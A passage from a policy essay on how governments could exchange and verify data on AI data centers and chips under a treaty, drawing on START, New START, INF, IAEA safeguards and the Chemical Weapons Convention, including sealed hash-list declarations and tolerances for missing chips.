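New START did not let inspectors visit test bombers, so it limited each side to ten. It also distinguished between where a bomber was based and where it was located. Kristensen found 36 retired B-52Gs listed as deployed at Minot in North Dakota, although they were in storage in Arizona. A reader who saw only the base would have been misled, so a compute declaration should record both a server's home site and its current location.

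Governments would probably want similar exclusions for data centers that do intelligence or military work. They could declare the number of chips in such a building while keeping inspectors out. But nobody can count chips from above as they can submarines. Still, a building's power supply limits how many chips it can run, to roughly 10,000 H100s for a 10-megawatt connection. A treaty could therefore cap the total power supply of the excluded buildings, though it would have to lower the cap as new chips did more work per watt.

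Whether such an exclusion is tolerable depends on what the agreement prohibits. If the agreement is meant only for transparency, a closed building with 10,000 H100s would leave a small gap in what the other side knows. Under the MIRI draft, the same building would be a serious loophole, because its chips could reach the prohibited amount of training in 28 hours.

### What a data center's entry would give away

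The table lists the main risks in an entry like the one for the imaginary Millbrook.

| Field | What it could reveal | Who could be harmed | Less revealing version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Where to aim a missile or send a saboteur | Host country, operator | Coordinates to the nearest minute |
| Site diagram | Where to cut off power or cooling | Host country, operator | Rooms and entrances only |
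| Main user | Who rents the site and how much computing capacity they have | Customer | A code for each user |
| Chip type and number | How large a model the user could train | Customer, operator | A range |
| Interconnects | Cluster design | Operator | Whether the links exceed the treaty's threshold |
| Serial numbers | Which shipments went to which buyer | Chip designer, operator | None that would still identify the chip |
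| Power and cooling | Room for expansion | Operator | Supply rounded to the nearest megawatt |
| Unfinished halls and forecasts | Expansion plans | Operator | One forecast for the whole country |

Some of these changes would barely weaken verification. Under the MIRI draft, whether chips form one cluster depends only on whether the links between them are fast enough, so the operator could answer yes or no and keep the network's layout secret until an inspection. START I's yearly forecasts covered each type of weapon nationally, without naming bases. A national forecast for chips would likewise keep competitors from learning which site a company planned to expand.

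Each user would need to have the same code at every site. If one developer rented chips at Millbrook and four other data centers, the other side would see the same code five times and could ask whether the developer was using the sites for a single training run. Analysts might guess who the largest users were, but smaller customers would be harder to identify.

Approximate figures work less well for chips. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets plants report their production of some bulk chemicals in ranges, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes or 10,000 to 100,000 tonnes. If chip declarations used the same ranges, a site with 20,000 chips could add 70,000 more without changing its entry. Even rounding to the nearest thousand would be risky. An operator could keep 499 extra chips at a site without changing the rounded figure, or nearly 200,000 across 400 sites. Inspectors therefore need exact numbers,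 and ranges are suitable only for publication.

Baker thinks states could accept disclosing the locations of their data centers. Nearly all states have told the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. Listing the largest data centers would also reveal little, since Epoch AI already publishes their names and estimated sizes. A government with its own satellites would learn little from the list, but a saboteur without them could learn more, especially about smaller sites, which is a good reason not to publish it.

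The nuclear precedent is less reassuring about business secrets, because American and Soviet missile bases did not compete commercially. An exchange between the United States and China would show Chinese officials how Amazon and Google build their clusters, and American officials how Alibaba and Huawei build theirs. START I let governments share the data with people who needed it for their official duties. A compute agreement could forbid officials from passing data to companies, but the other side would be unlikely to detect violations.

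### A sealed list for five sites

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) proposes a way for a state to commit itself to a complete list without handing it over. The scheme was designed for North Korea. The United States wanted a full declaration of the country's nuclear sites, but to North Korea this would have been a target list for an American attack if the talks failed.

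The method uses a hash function, the same kind of calculation that would produce the digital fingerprint of an operator's ledger. The function turns text into a code, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the code. Suppose a small country with five data centers divides its map into eight squares and writes an entry for each square, including the empty ones.

| Square | Sealed entry | What the other side knows after the first visit |
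|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 chips | Nothing |
| 2 | 25,000 chips | Nothing |
| 3 | No site | Nothing |
| 4 | 40,000 chips | 40,000 chips, confirmed |
| 5 | 12,000 chips | Nothing |
| 6 | No site | Nothing |
| 7 | 60,000 chips | Nothing |
| 8 | No site | Nothing |

The exchange then works as follows:

1. The country adds a long random number to each entry and hashes it, which gives eight codes, C1 to C8.
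2. It hashes the codes in pairs. C1 and C2 give a new code, C12, and the other pairs give C34, C56 and C78.
3. It hashes C12 with C34 to get C1234, and C56 with C78 to get C5678. Hashing those two gives one final code for the whole list.
4. It hands over only the final code, which can be as short as 64 letters and digits.
5. To open square 4, it reveals the entry and its random number, plus three codes: C3, C12 and C5678.
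6. The other side hashes the entry to get C4, combines it with C3 to get C34, combines that with C12 to get C1234, and combines that with C5678. If the result matches the final code, the entry was on the original list.
7. Inspectors visit square 4 and count the chips.

If the country had changed 40,000 to 30,000 before the visit, the last calculation would have given a different code. The other side still does not know whether there is anything in square 3, because the code for an empty square looks like any other. Without the random numbers, somebody who had C3 could hash every likely entry for square 3, from no chips to a million, until one matched.

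The scheme also helps with suspected hidden sites. If the other side suspects a data center in square 6, it can ask the country to open that entry. The entry lists no site, so inspectors would have to visit to confirm this. If they find a data center, the country cannot claim it had always meant to declare it. Philippe and colleagues argue that this risk would encourage a state to make its list complete from the start. However, asking also shows the country which places the other side's intelligence agencies are watching.

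A real map would need far more squares. For North Korea, Philippe and colleagues used a grid with one point per minute of latitude and longitude, which gave 151,200 points for an expected 100 to 200 sites. The same grid over the mainland United States would have about five million points. Opening one entry would then take 23 codes instead of three, which a computer could check almost instantly.

Entries can also have layers. The first layer might give a site's location and whether it has more than 10,000 chips. A second layer, which the operator opens just before an inspection, could contain the exact number of chips, their serial numbers and the customer. Because the operator would have sealed the serial numbers months earlier, it could not borrow chips from another site to make up a shortfall.

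### What sealing cannot do

A sealed list can still be false. If one of the five sites has a false entry and inspectors choose two sites at random, they have a 40 percent chance of visiting it. If the inspected country chooses the order, it can leave that site until last. Philippe and colleagues recognize that random choice would give the United States more confidence, but expect North Korea might prefer to begin with sites that are already known or less sensitive.

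Keeping entries sealed also delays the outside checks that make detailed lists useful, because analysts cannot compare an unopened entry with a satellite photograph or an invoice. Sealing the entries for Colossus 2 or Stargate would therefore make little sense, since both sites are public knowledge. Sealing would be more useful for smaller sites, or for a first list that governments exchange while still negotiating an agreement they might not reach.

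The North Korean plan assumed a freeze in which nothing moved between sites. Data centers replace chips every day, so a list sealed in January would soon be out of date. Perry (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, describes a system that tracks warheads as they move. Each warhead has a "passport", a chain of sealed entries in which each new entry is tied to the one before, so nobody can rewrite the history. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it, confirms that each change follows the treaty's rules. For example, it could show that a warhead had moved to a permitted site without revealing which one.

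The idea of sealing stockpile declarations goes back at least to a 2005 National Academies study. Perry's team showed a prototype to the State Department in 2023. It combines American and Russian hash functions, so it stays secure as long as either function does. An exchange with China could add the Chinese standard, SM3.

Perry acknowledges that the system depends on accurate records. The argument for trusting them is that both countries need reliable inventories to avoid losing a warhead, and that foreign intelligence might expose a second, false set of records. Companies need accurate inventories too, but losing a few chips is a minor expense. Omitting a few thousand chips from the records would also be easier than omitting a few warheads.

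A state could use sealed lists even without a treaty partner. UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, suggests that a state could promise to limit its deployed silo missiles and periodically prove that some silos are empty. It would use publicly generated random numbers to choose which silos to open for satellites to photograph. This would not work as well for data centers, because a satellite cannot see whether a rack is empty. It might detect that a large hall had gone cold, which would suggest that the chips inside were off.

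### Rival inspectors or international ones

Another way to protect company secrets is to give the data to an international organization instead of a rival government. In past treaties, this choice depended largely on the number of member countries. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, used a database at Uppsala University to study 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Countries in bilateral treaties relied on each other's inspectors 95 percent of the time and on inspectors from an organization 4.9 percent of the time. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an organization 47.4 percent of the time.

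One reason to use a common inspectorate is that the number of two-way exchanges grows quickly as more countries join. Two countries need one exchange, but ten would need 45, and 100 would need 4,950. With an inspectorate, each country sends a single report. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

The figures count mechanisms, and a single treaty can contain many. START I had about a dozen types of inspection, so a few agreements between Washington and Moscow could account for much of the bilateral result. The figures also don't measure which kind of inspector works better. Still, they suggest there is little precedent for a compute agreement with dozens of members to rely only on mutual inspections.

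In the database, organizations used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. Remote monitoring would suit data centers, where the work can change minutes after inspectors leave. But all ten clauses protecting satellites from interference and all seven bans on concealment were in bilateral treaties. MIRI's draft has many members and a ban on concealment, a combination that does not appear in the database.

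Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organization modeled on the chemical weapons inspectorate. It would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud services. Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no state would have to accuse another. But the parties would first have to agree on what counts as unusual, and a product launch might look much like a secret training run.

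Staffing could be a problem. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An organization that had to judge what a model could do would struggle to hire such engineers, but one that mainly checked serial numbers and power meters could hire data center technicians instead.

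### How chemical plants and nuclear facilities report

Writers who favor international inspectorates often point out that the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) already deal with civilian goods and private firms. START's inspectors, by contrast, dealt almost entirely with armed forces and weapons factories.

| | START I and New START | Nuclear safeguards | Chemical Weapons Convention |
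|---|---|---|---|
| Typical owner | Armed forces | Power companies, laboratories | Chemical companies |
| Who reports | Government | Facility, through its government | Plant, through a national authority |
| Who receives the data | The other government | IAEA | OPCW |
| Level of detail | Individual missiles and launchers | Itemized list of nuclear material | Often a range of tonnes |
| Who inspects | The other side | IAEA staff | OPCW staff |

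Under nuclear safeguards, facility operators count and measure all their nuclear material and list its type, quantity, location and physical form, along with any changes since the last report. The IAEA keeps this list confidential and uses it to check the facility's stock balance. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) proposes a similar "Hardware Inventory Report" for data centers.

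The report Krawec describes would cover chips, ordinary processors, server boards, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. That is more than a chip count requires, and each extra field could reveal something about a company's design. Krawec thinks developers might accept the report if it stayed confidential, but rates it low on feasibility because no central body has the authority to demand it. Krawec rates a public database of news, company announcements and shipping information as much more feasible, since researchers could build it without anyone's permission.

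The chemical system adds a national office between companies and the inspectorate. According to *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms*, from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, a plant declares its activities, the government gives it a site code, and the national authority files the declaration with the OPCW. Reports on the previous year are due by 31 March and plans for the following year by 1 November. The authority must report any addition to a plant's plans at least five days before the activity begins.

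Chemical companies already disclose future production to an international body, which is a useful precedent for disclosing data centers' expansion plans. Yearly reports would be too slow for data centers, though, because at the recent pace the largest one would more than triple in size between reports.

The chemical convention also asks for less information about less dangerous substances. Plants that make the chemicals of greatest concern in its second category are subject to inspection if they produce more than 10 kilograms a year. For other chemicals in that category, the threshold is 1 or 10 tonnes. Plants that make ordinary organic chemicals are listed only if they produce more than 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, according to India's National Authority. A compute agreement could similarly require every field from a site like Millbrook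 but only a location and chip count from a university with 240 H100-equivalents.

The UK government's *Annual anticipated electronic declaration for Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2025) applies its 30-tonne threshold to total production across a site, so a company cannot avoid reporting by dividing the work among several buildings. The same rule would prevent the owner of a data center campus from avoiding declaration by listing it as several smaller facilities.

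In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) publishes the chemical declaration forms, including one for ordinary plants to certify that nothing has changed. The bureau also enforces export controls on AI chips, so it has experience both in collecting data from companies for an international inspectorate and in regulating the chip trade. It would probably need many more staff to take on a chip register.

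### The case for keeping the exchange reciprocal

START's approach has advantages that an inspectorate might lose. Each government checked the data that affected its own security, using satellites and intelligence it would not have given to an international body, so it did not have to rely on a neutral organization to judge whether the other side was complying. And because each side opened its bases to the same inspections, neither had much reason to demand more access than it was prepared to give.

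Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, scored the verification systems of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. The three missile treaties came first:

| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |

Wan and colleagues credit the top scores to political symmetry, since Washington and Moscow were equally motivated to demand thorough verification and equally able to insist on it. The scores measure each system's design, such as the number of mechanisms and how much inspectors could see, rather than how well it caught violations, and they depend on how each feature is weighted. The Iran deal came fourth even though it relied on IAEA inspectors and its obligations fell mainly on one country, so a strong system does not always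 require reciprocity.

A data exchange would be less symmetrical for chips than for missiles. Nearly all the largest known sites are in the United States, so American companies would have more secrets at risk. A lower threshold would reduce this imbalance somewhat by adding more Chinese sites to the list.

An inspectorate could protect those secrets by withholding site entries from all member governments and reporting only whether the entries were accurate. The United States and China would then have to trust its conclusions about each other, and the MIRI drafters doubt they would. If it showed both governments every entry, it would protect companies no better than a direct exchange.

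As a compromise, the United States and China could exchange exact data while other countries reported to an inspectorate. They could seal customer names and cluster design details, and open them only for a site that inspectors had chosen. But if an American company ran a large data center in Malaysia, Malaysia would report it to the inspectorate, and the site would be missing from the list that Washington gave Beijing. An American company could then move chips out of China's sight by building abroad, unless the inspectorate showed China Malaysia's entry or the owner's government also had to declare the site.

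## When data are wrong, disputed or withheld

A list with thousands of entries will contain mistakes even if both sides are honest, so a mismatch alone does not show that anyone cheated. Under the missile treaties, the two governments usually corrected small errors without much trouble. They argued for six years about one Russian cruise missile and never agreed. Under New START, Russia eventually stopped sending data.

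### The Poseidon in the museum

Russian inspectors visiting Washington under START I saw a Poseidon, an old American submarine-launched missile, on display at the Navy Yard museum. The United States had not listed it. START I limited the number of missiles each side could put on display after signature, and it listed older displays separately to avoid confusion. The Poseidon was an inert mock-up that had been at the museum since 1980. The U.S. State Department's *Attachment to the Statement by the United States Representative* (1995) explains that American officials had left it off the list by accident and would add it in the next update.

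In another error, START I's memorandum swapped the American designations for two Soviet bombers, the M-4 (Bison A) and the 3MS-2 (Bison B). The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding* notes the mistake and says Washington was informing Moscow of it. Neither error affected the number of weapons counted toward the treaty's limits.

Each treaty had a standing commission where delegations could settle such matters. INF had the Special Verification Commission, START I the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, and New START the Bilateral Consultative Commission. START I's commission could change the memorandum without a formal amendment, provided the change did not affect any party's substantive rights or obligations. A U.S. Department of Defense list of that commission's agreements has 55 numbered titles, including some for corrections to coordinates and to technical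 data for structures that housed rail-mobile launchers.

The commission also dealt with doubts about what inspectors had seen. Russian inspectors needed to confirm that each Minuteman III missile carried no more than three warheads, and they were worried by the covers over them. At one inspection, American escorts loosened the cords so that the soft covers draped over the warheads and showed their rough size and shape.

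Some disagreements did not need settling. The United States still had 26 first stages from the older Minuteman I, which were the same size as those of the Minuteman III. Russia insisted on treating them as Minuteman IIIs. The United States put identifying decals on them and argued that the disagreement had no practical consequences, because the treaty did not limit how many of either missile could be kept in storage.

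Most errors in a compute declaration would be just as routine, but there would be far more of them. If one serial number in a thousand were wrong, Millbrook's first list would contain 100 errors, and a worldwide register of 20 million chips would contain 20,000. START I's commission ended sessions in December 1995, May 1996, October 1996 and June 1997, five to eight months apart. A body that met this often could set the rules for corrections, but technical staff would have to make them through a channel open every day.

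### Six years of argument over the 9M729

INF's commission was much less successful with the 9M729, the Russian ground-launched cruise missile that the United States said broke the treaty. The dates below come from the Congressional Research Service.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2000s | Russia probably starts developing the missile, according to US intelligence |
| 2013 | The Obama administration raises its concerns with Russia |
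| July 2014 | The State Department publicly accuses Russia of a violation |
| November 2016 | INF's commission discusses the dispute and makes no progress |
| December 2016 | Russia apparently deploys the missile |
| Late 2017 | Washington reveals the missile's Russian name; Moscow acknowledges the missile but denies a violation; the commission meets again |
| October 2018 | President Trump announces that the United States will leave the treaty |
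| January 2019 | Last talks in Geneva fail |
| 2 February 2019 | The United States gives six months' notice; both sides suspend participation |
| 2 August 2019 | The treaty ends |

The dispute was about how far Russia's 9M729 missile could fly. INF allowed tests from a fixed launcher at ranges beyond 500 kilometers if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said that Russia had tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher at ranges well beyond 500 kilometers, then from a mobile launcher at shorter ranges. Each kind of test could look lawful by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range.

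A limit on AI training could have the same weakness. A developer could stop a run at 9 × 10^23 operations, save the model, and later resume training it for another 9 × 10^23. Each run would be below the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24, but the two together would use almost twice that. To prevent this, the limit would have to apply to the total operations used to train a model, across all runs.

Russia's deputy foreign minister called the American claims "fabrications" and said that the 9M729 had flown less than 480 kilometers in a 2017 test at maximum range. Russia also complained about American launchers in Romania. In January 2019 it offered to display the missile and show that it could not reach a banned range, if the United States would show that the launchers could not be converted to fire banned cruise missiles. The United States refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile. Andrea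 Thompson, the State Department's senior arms-control official, said that inspecting the missile would not show how far it could fly. Russia then showed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés and reporters, but American and NATO officials stayed away.

INF's inspection rights had expired in 2001, although the ban had no end date. Continued inspections might not have caught the 9M729, since inspectors could visit only listed sites and could not tell a missile's range by looking at it. But they would have given American officials a regular reason to visit former Russian missile bases. A compute agreement's inspection rights should last as long as its limits, especially since owners would keep buying new chips.

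Disputes about chip hardware would be easier to settle than disputes about past training. If one side claimed that a new chip was too slow to count as an AI chip, the other could test a sample. A dispute about past training would be much more like the 9M729 case. The accuser might have evidence from a spy or an intercepted message that it could not publish, and inspectors visiting the data center would see only what the chips were doing that day.

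### How New START's data stopped

The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. American officials were ready to host Russian inspectors again by June 2022, but in August Russia refused an American inspection. *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* (Bugos, 2023) recounts that Russia blamed Western sanctions for keeping its inspectors from getting visas and flights. The United States replied that the inspectors had valid visas and could fly. The treaty's commission was due to discuss the problem in Egypt in November, but Russia called off the meeting at the last minute.

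Russia also had an older complaint about the American list. The United States had converted 56 submarine launch tubes and 41 B-52H bombers so that they no longer counted, and Russia said it could not confirm the conversions. Together these equaled about an eighth of the 800 launchers each side was allowed. The State Department answered that it had exhibited the converted items and that Russia could inspect them.

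President Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending New START, although the treaty had no provision for suspension. His main grievance was American support for Ukraine, which correcting the data could not have resolved. The United States offered to keep exchanging the six-monthly figures, as Fortune (2023) reported, but Russia declined, and the United States then withheld its own.

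| Information | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections on its territory | Refused from August 2022 | Revoked Russian inspectors' visas in June 2023 |
| Six-monthly data | Withheld from March 2023 | Withheld from March 2023 |
| Notifications of changes | Stopped 28 February 2023 | Stopped 1 June 2023 |
| Missile test data | Refused to meet to agree on an exchange | Stopped |
| Notices of missile launches | Continued | Continued |

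The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) describes the American steps as proportionate and reversible. In May 2023 the United States published its national totals, a small part of the data it was withholding from Russia. Launch notices continued because they came under a separate 1988 agreement, and the United States also kept sending notices of major exercises under a 1989 agreement.

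The Deep Cuts Commission's *The Uncertain Future of New START* (2023) judged that satellites and other national technical means could probably still track each side's missiles, launchers and bombers with fairly high confidence, but that confidence about warheads would decline. American officials no longer received warhead totals for each Russian base and could no longer look under the nose cones of up to ten missiles a year.

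In January 2025 the U.S. State Department reported high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024, but thought it might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. According to the Federation of American Scientists, that judgment rested on national technical means. The State Department considered inspections and data uniquely valuable for this question, but acknowledged that they would not have removed all the uncertainty.

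A state that withheld its chip data would leave the other side worse off than one that withheld missile data. Chips are as hard to count from above as warheads, and the last register would go out of date much faster than a list of missiles. Analysts would still have satellite images of new buildings, power estimates and foreign suppliers' sales records.

Withholding its own data in return might also be a weak response for the United States, because Epoch AI already publishes estimates for most of the largest American sites. As a partial safeguard modeled on the launch notices, governments could put a few essential messages, such as notice of a very large new data center, in a separate agreement that would continue if the main one broke down.

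### Finding 1,300 missing chips

A ladder of responses sets out in advance how large a mismatch can be before somebody has to explain it, how long they have, and when inspectors return. The deadlines should depend on what the missing chips could do. Under the MIRI draft's assumptions, *n* H100s take about 11,700 ÷ *n* days to reach its training ceiling, so 100 missing chips would need 117 days and 1,000 would need about 12. A site the size of Millbrook could use these steps:

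| Chips missing | Time to explain | If the explanation fails |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | Until the next register, at most 90 days | Their serial numbers go on a shared list of missing chips |
| 101 to 1,000 | 7 days | Inspectors return within 2 days |
| More than 1,000 | 2 days | Inspectors return within 1 day, and the commission meets within a week |

The same steps would apply to surplus chips, which might be missing from another site.

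Suppose Millbrook declares 100,000 chips, but inspectors find 96,000 installed and 2,700 spares, leaving 1,300 missing. The missing chips could reach the draft's ceiling in nine days, so the operator has two days to respond.

| Day | What the operator or inspectors find | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The count is 98,700 | 1,300 |
| 2 | A repair firm has 800 chips, and their serial numbers match | 500 |
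| 7 | A delivery of 345 spares is late, but staff had already added it to the list | 155 |
| 9 | Inspectors return and find 120 failed chips that nobody had logged | 35 |

The last 35 chips go on the shared list. If one of them later appears at a repair shop or in another country's register, officials will know where it came from. A transparency agreement covering sites above 10,000 chips could require nothing further. But 35 chips are more than twice what the MIRI draft lets anybody keep together outside a monitored facility, and they could reach the draft's training ceiling in eleven months.

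The ladder would also put pressure on an operator that had really sent 500 spares to a secret site. The operator would have to name a repair firm or a delivery, and a foreign supplier's records could contradict that claim. However, the deadlines run from the day inspectors notice the gap, and the chips might have left months earlier. No ladder is fast enough for very large losses, because 10,000 chips need only 28 hours.

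An operator might instead remove 100 chips after every register. Over a year, that would total 400 chips from one site, or 160,000 from 400 sites. The tolerance should therefore apply to all chips missing since the first list, which would limit the possible loss across the 400 sites to 40,000.

A second tolerance, for the national total, could further reduce the number of chips a country could remove undetected, because honest counting errors go in both directions and partly cancel out. If 400 sites each have an independent error of typically 50 chips, too many or too few, the national error is typically 50 × √400, or 1,000. An error above 3,000 would be very unlikely. If every site secretly removed 50 chips, the total would be 20,000 short. The test would fail if all the operators used inventory software with the same fault. It would also need an allowance for unlogged scrap, which always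 makes the count too low.

### Who decides what is close enough

The arithmetic shows what a tolerance would let through, but governments would still have to decide whether to accept it. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) illustrates this with the talks on banning nuclear tests. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Inspectors would have visited places where instruments had detected a tremor that could have been an earthquake or an underground test.

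Daley argues that neither number of inspections, three or seven, came from seismology, and that each was a political judgment about how much doubt a government should accept. If one of 70 unexplained tremors in a year had been a secret test, three random inspections would have had a 4 percent chance of finding it, and seven a 10 percent chance. Inspectors could have improved these odds by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but nothing in the calculation makes seven adequate and three inadequate. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

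The State Department made a similar judgment in its 2025 report. It called the possible excess of Russian warheads a serious compliance concern and would not certify that Russia was complying, but it concluded that Russia's violations did not threaten American national security. A government that wanted to leave the treaty could have cited the same evidence as justification.

Daley warns that opponents of an AI agreement could present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify it. Satisfying them would require more intrusive inspections, which would increase fears of spying and lead governments to restrict access. Those restrictions would leave more doubt, and the opponents could demand still more inspections. Better AI tools could make this worse by helping analysts extract secrets from data that had seemed harmless.

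To limit such disputes, Daley proposes joint tests before governments take fixed positions, with agreed assumptions about how a cheater might behave, disclosed funding and independent replication. In a fairly simple trial for chip counts, American and Chinese technicians could each count the hardware at a few volunteer data centers and compare the results with the operators' records. A tolerance of 100 chips would be generous if honest sites were usually within 20 of their records, but it would cause frequent false alarms if they were often off by 500. Both governments could then argue from the same error rates, though they might still disagree about the risk.

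### Whether commissions are fast enough

Twenty-eight months passed between the public American accusation about the 9M729 and the first commission meeting on it. If the largest data center doubled every seven months, it would grow sixteenfold in that time. If better methods cut the computing needed for training by a factor of three each year, a model that took 13,000 chips to train at the time of the accusation would take about 1,000 by the meeting.

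Daley points out that a system gives no warning if it detects a prohibited training run only after somebody has copied the model. Daley wants monitoring during training, a rapid way to challenge suspicious activity, and graduated penalties such as extra inspections or the loss of market access. Scientists spent two decades developing much of the verification system for the later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but Daley thinks AI would need faster preparation, with short cycles of testing and revision.

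Faster procedures would help most with honest errors. If one register in twenty had a gap above 100 chips, 400 sites reporting quarterly would produce 80 cases a year. Technical staff could settle most of these in a week and leave the rest to the commission. But the commission could do little if one side refused to take part. In March 2023 the United States proposed an emergency session of New START's commission, and Russia promptly rejected it.

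A compute agreement could therefore include consequences that take effect without a meeting. If Millbrook's operator missed a deadline, for example, it might have to switch off one hall until it accounted for the missing chips, and a power meter would confirm that the hall was off. The missing chips could still be working elsewhere, but the operator would lose the use of the hall for as long as it delayed. The shutdown would have to be based on a count that both the inspectors and their escorts had signed, since otherwise a rival could shut down a data center just by making an accusation. A government determined to leave the agreement could still ignore the rule, as Russia ignored New START's requirement for at least two commission sessions a year.

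The United States and China would also start with little shared experience. Their officials last met formally on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. In 2026, according to the Arms Control Association, the two sides talked quietly on the sidelines of multilateral gatherings about American allegations of Chinese nuclear testing. Washington and Moscow agreed on their message centers before they signed INF. Washington and Beijing could similarly open a technical channel for chip data and practice correcting trial lists before either side had a serious accusation to make.
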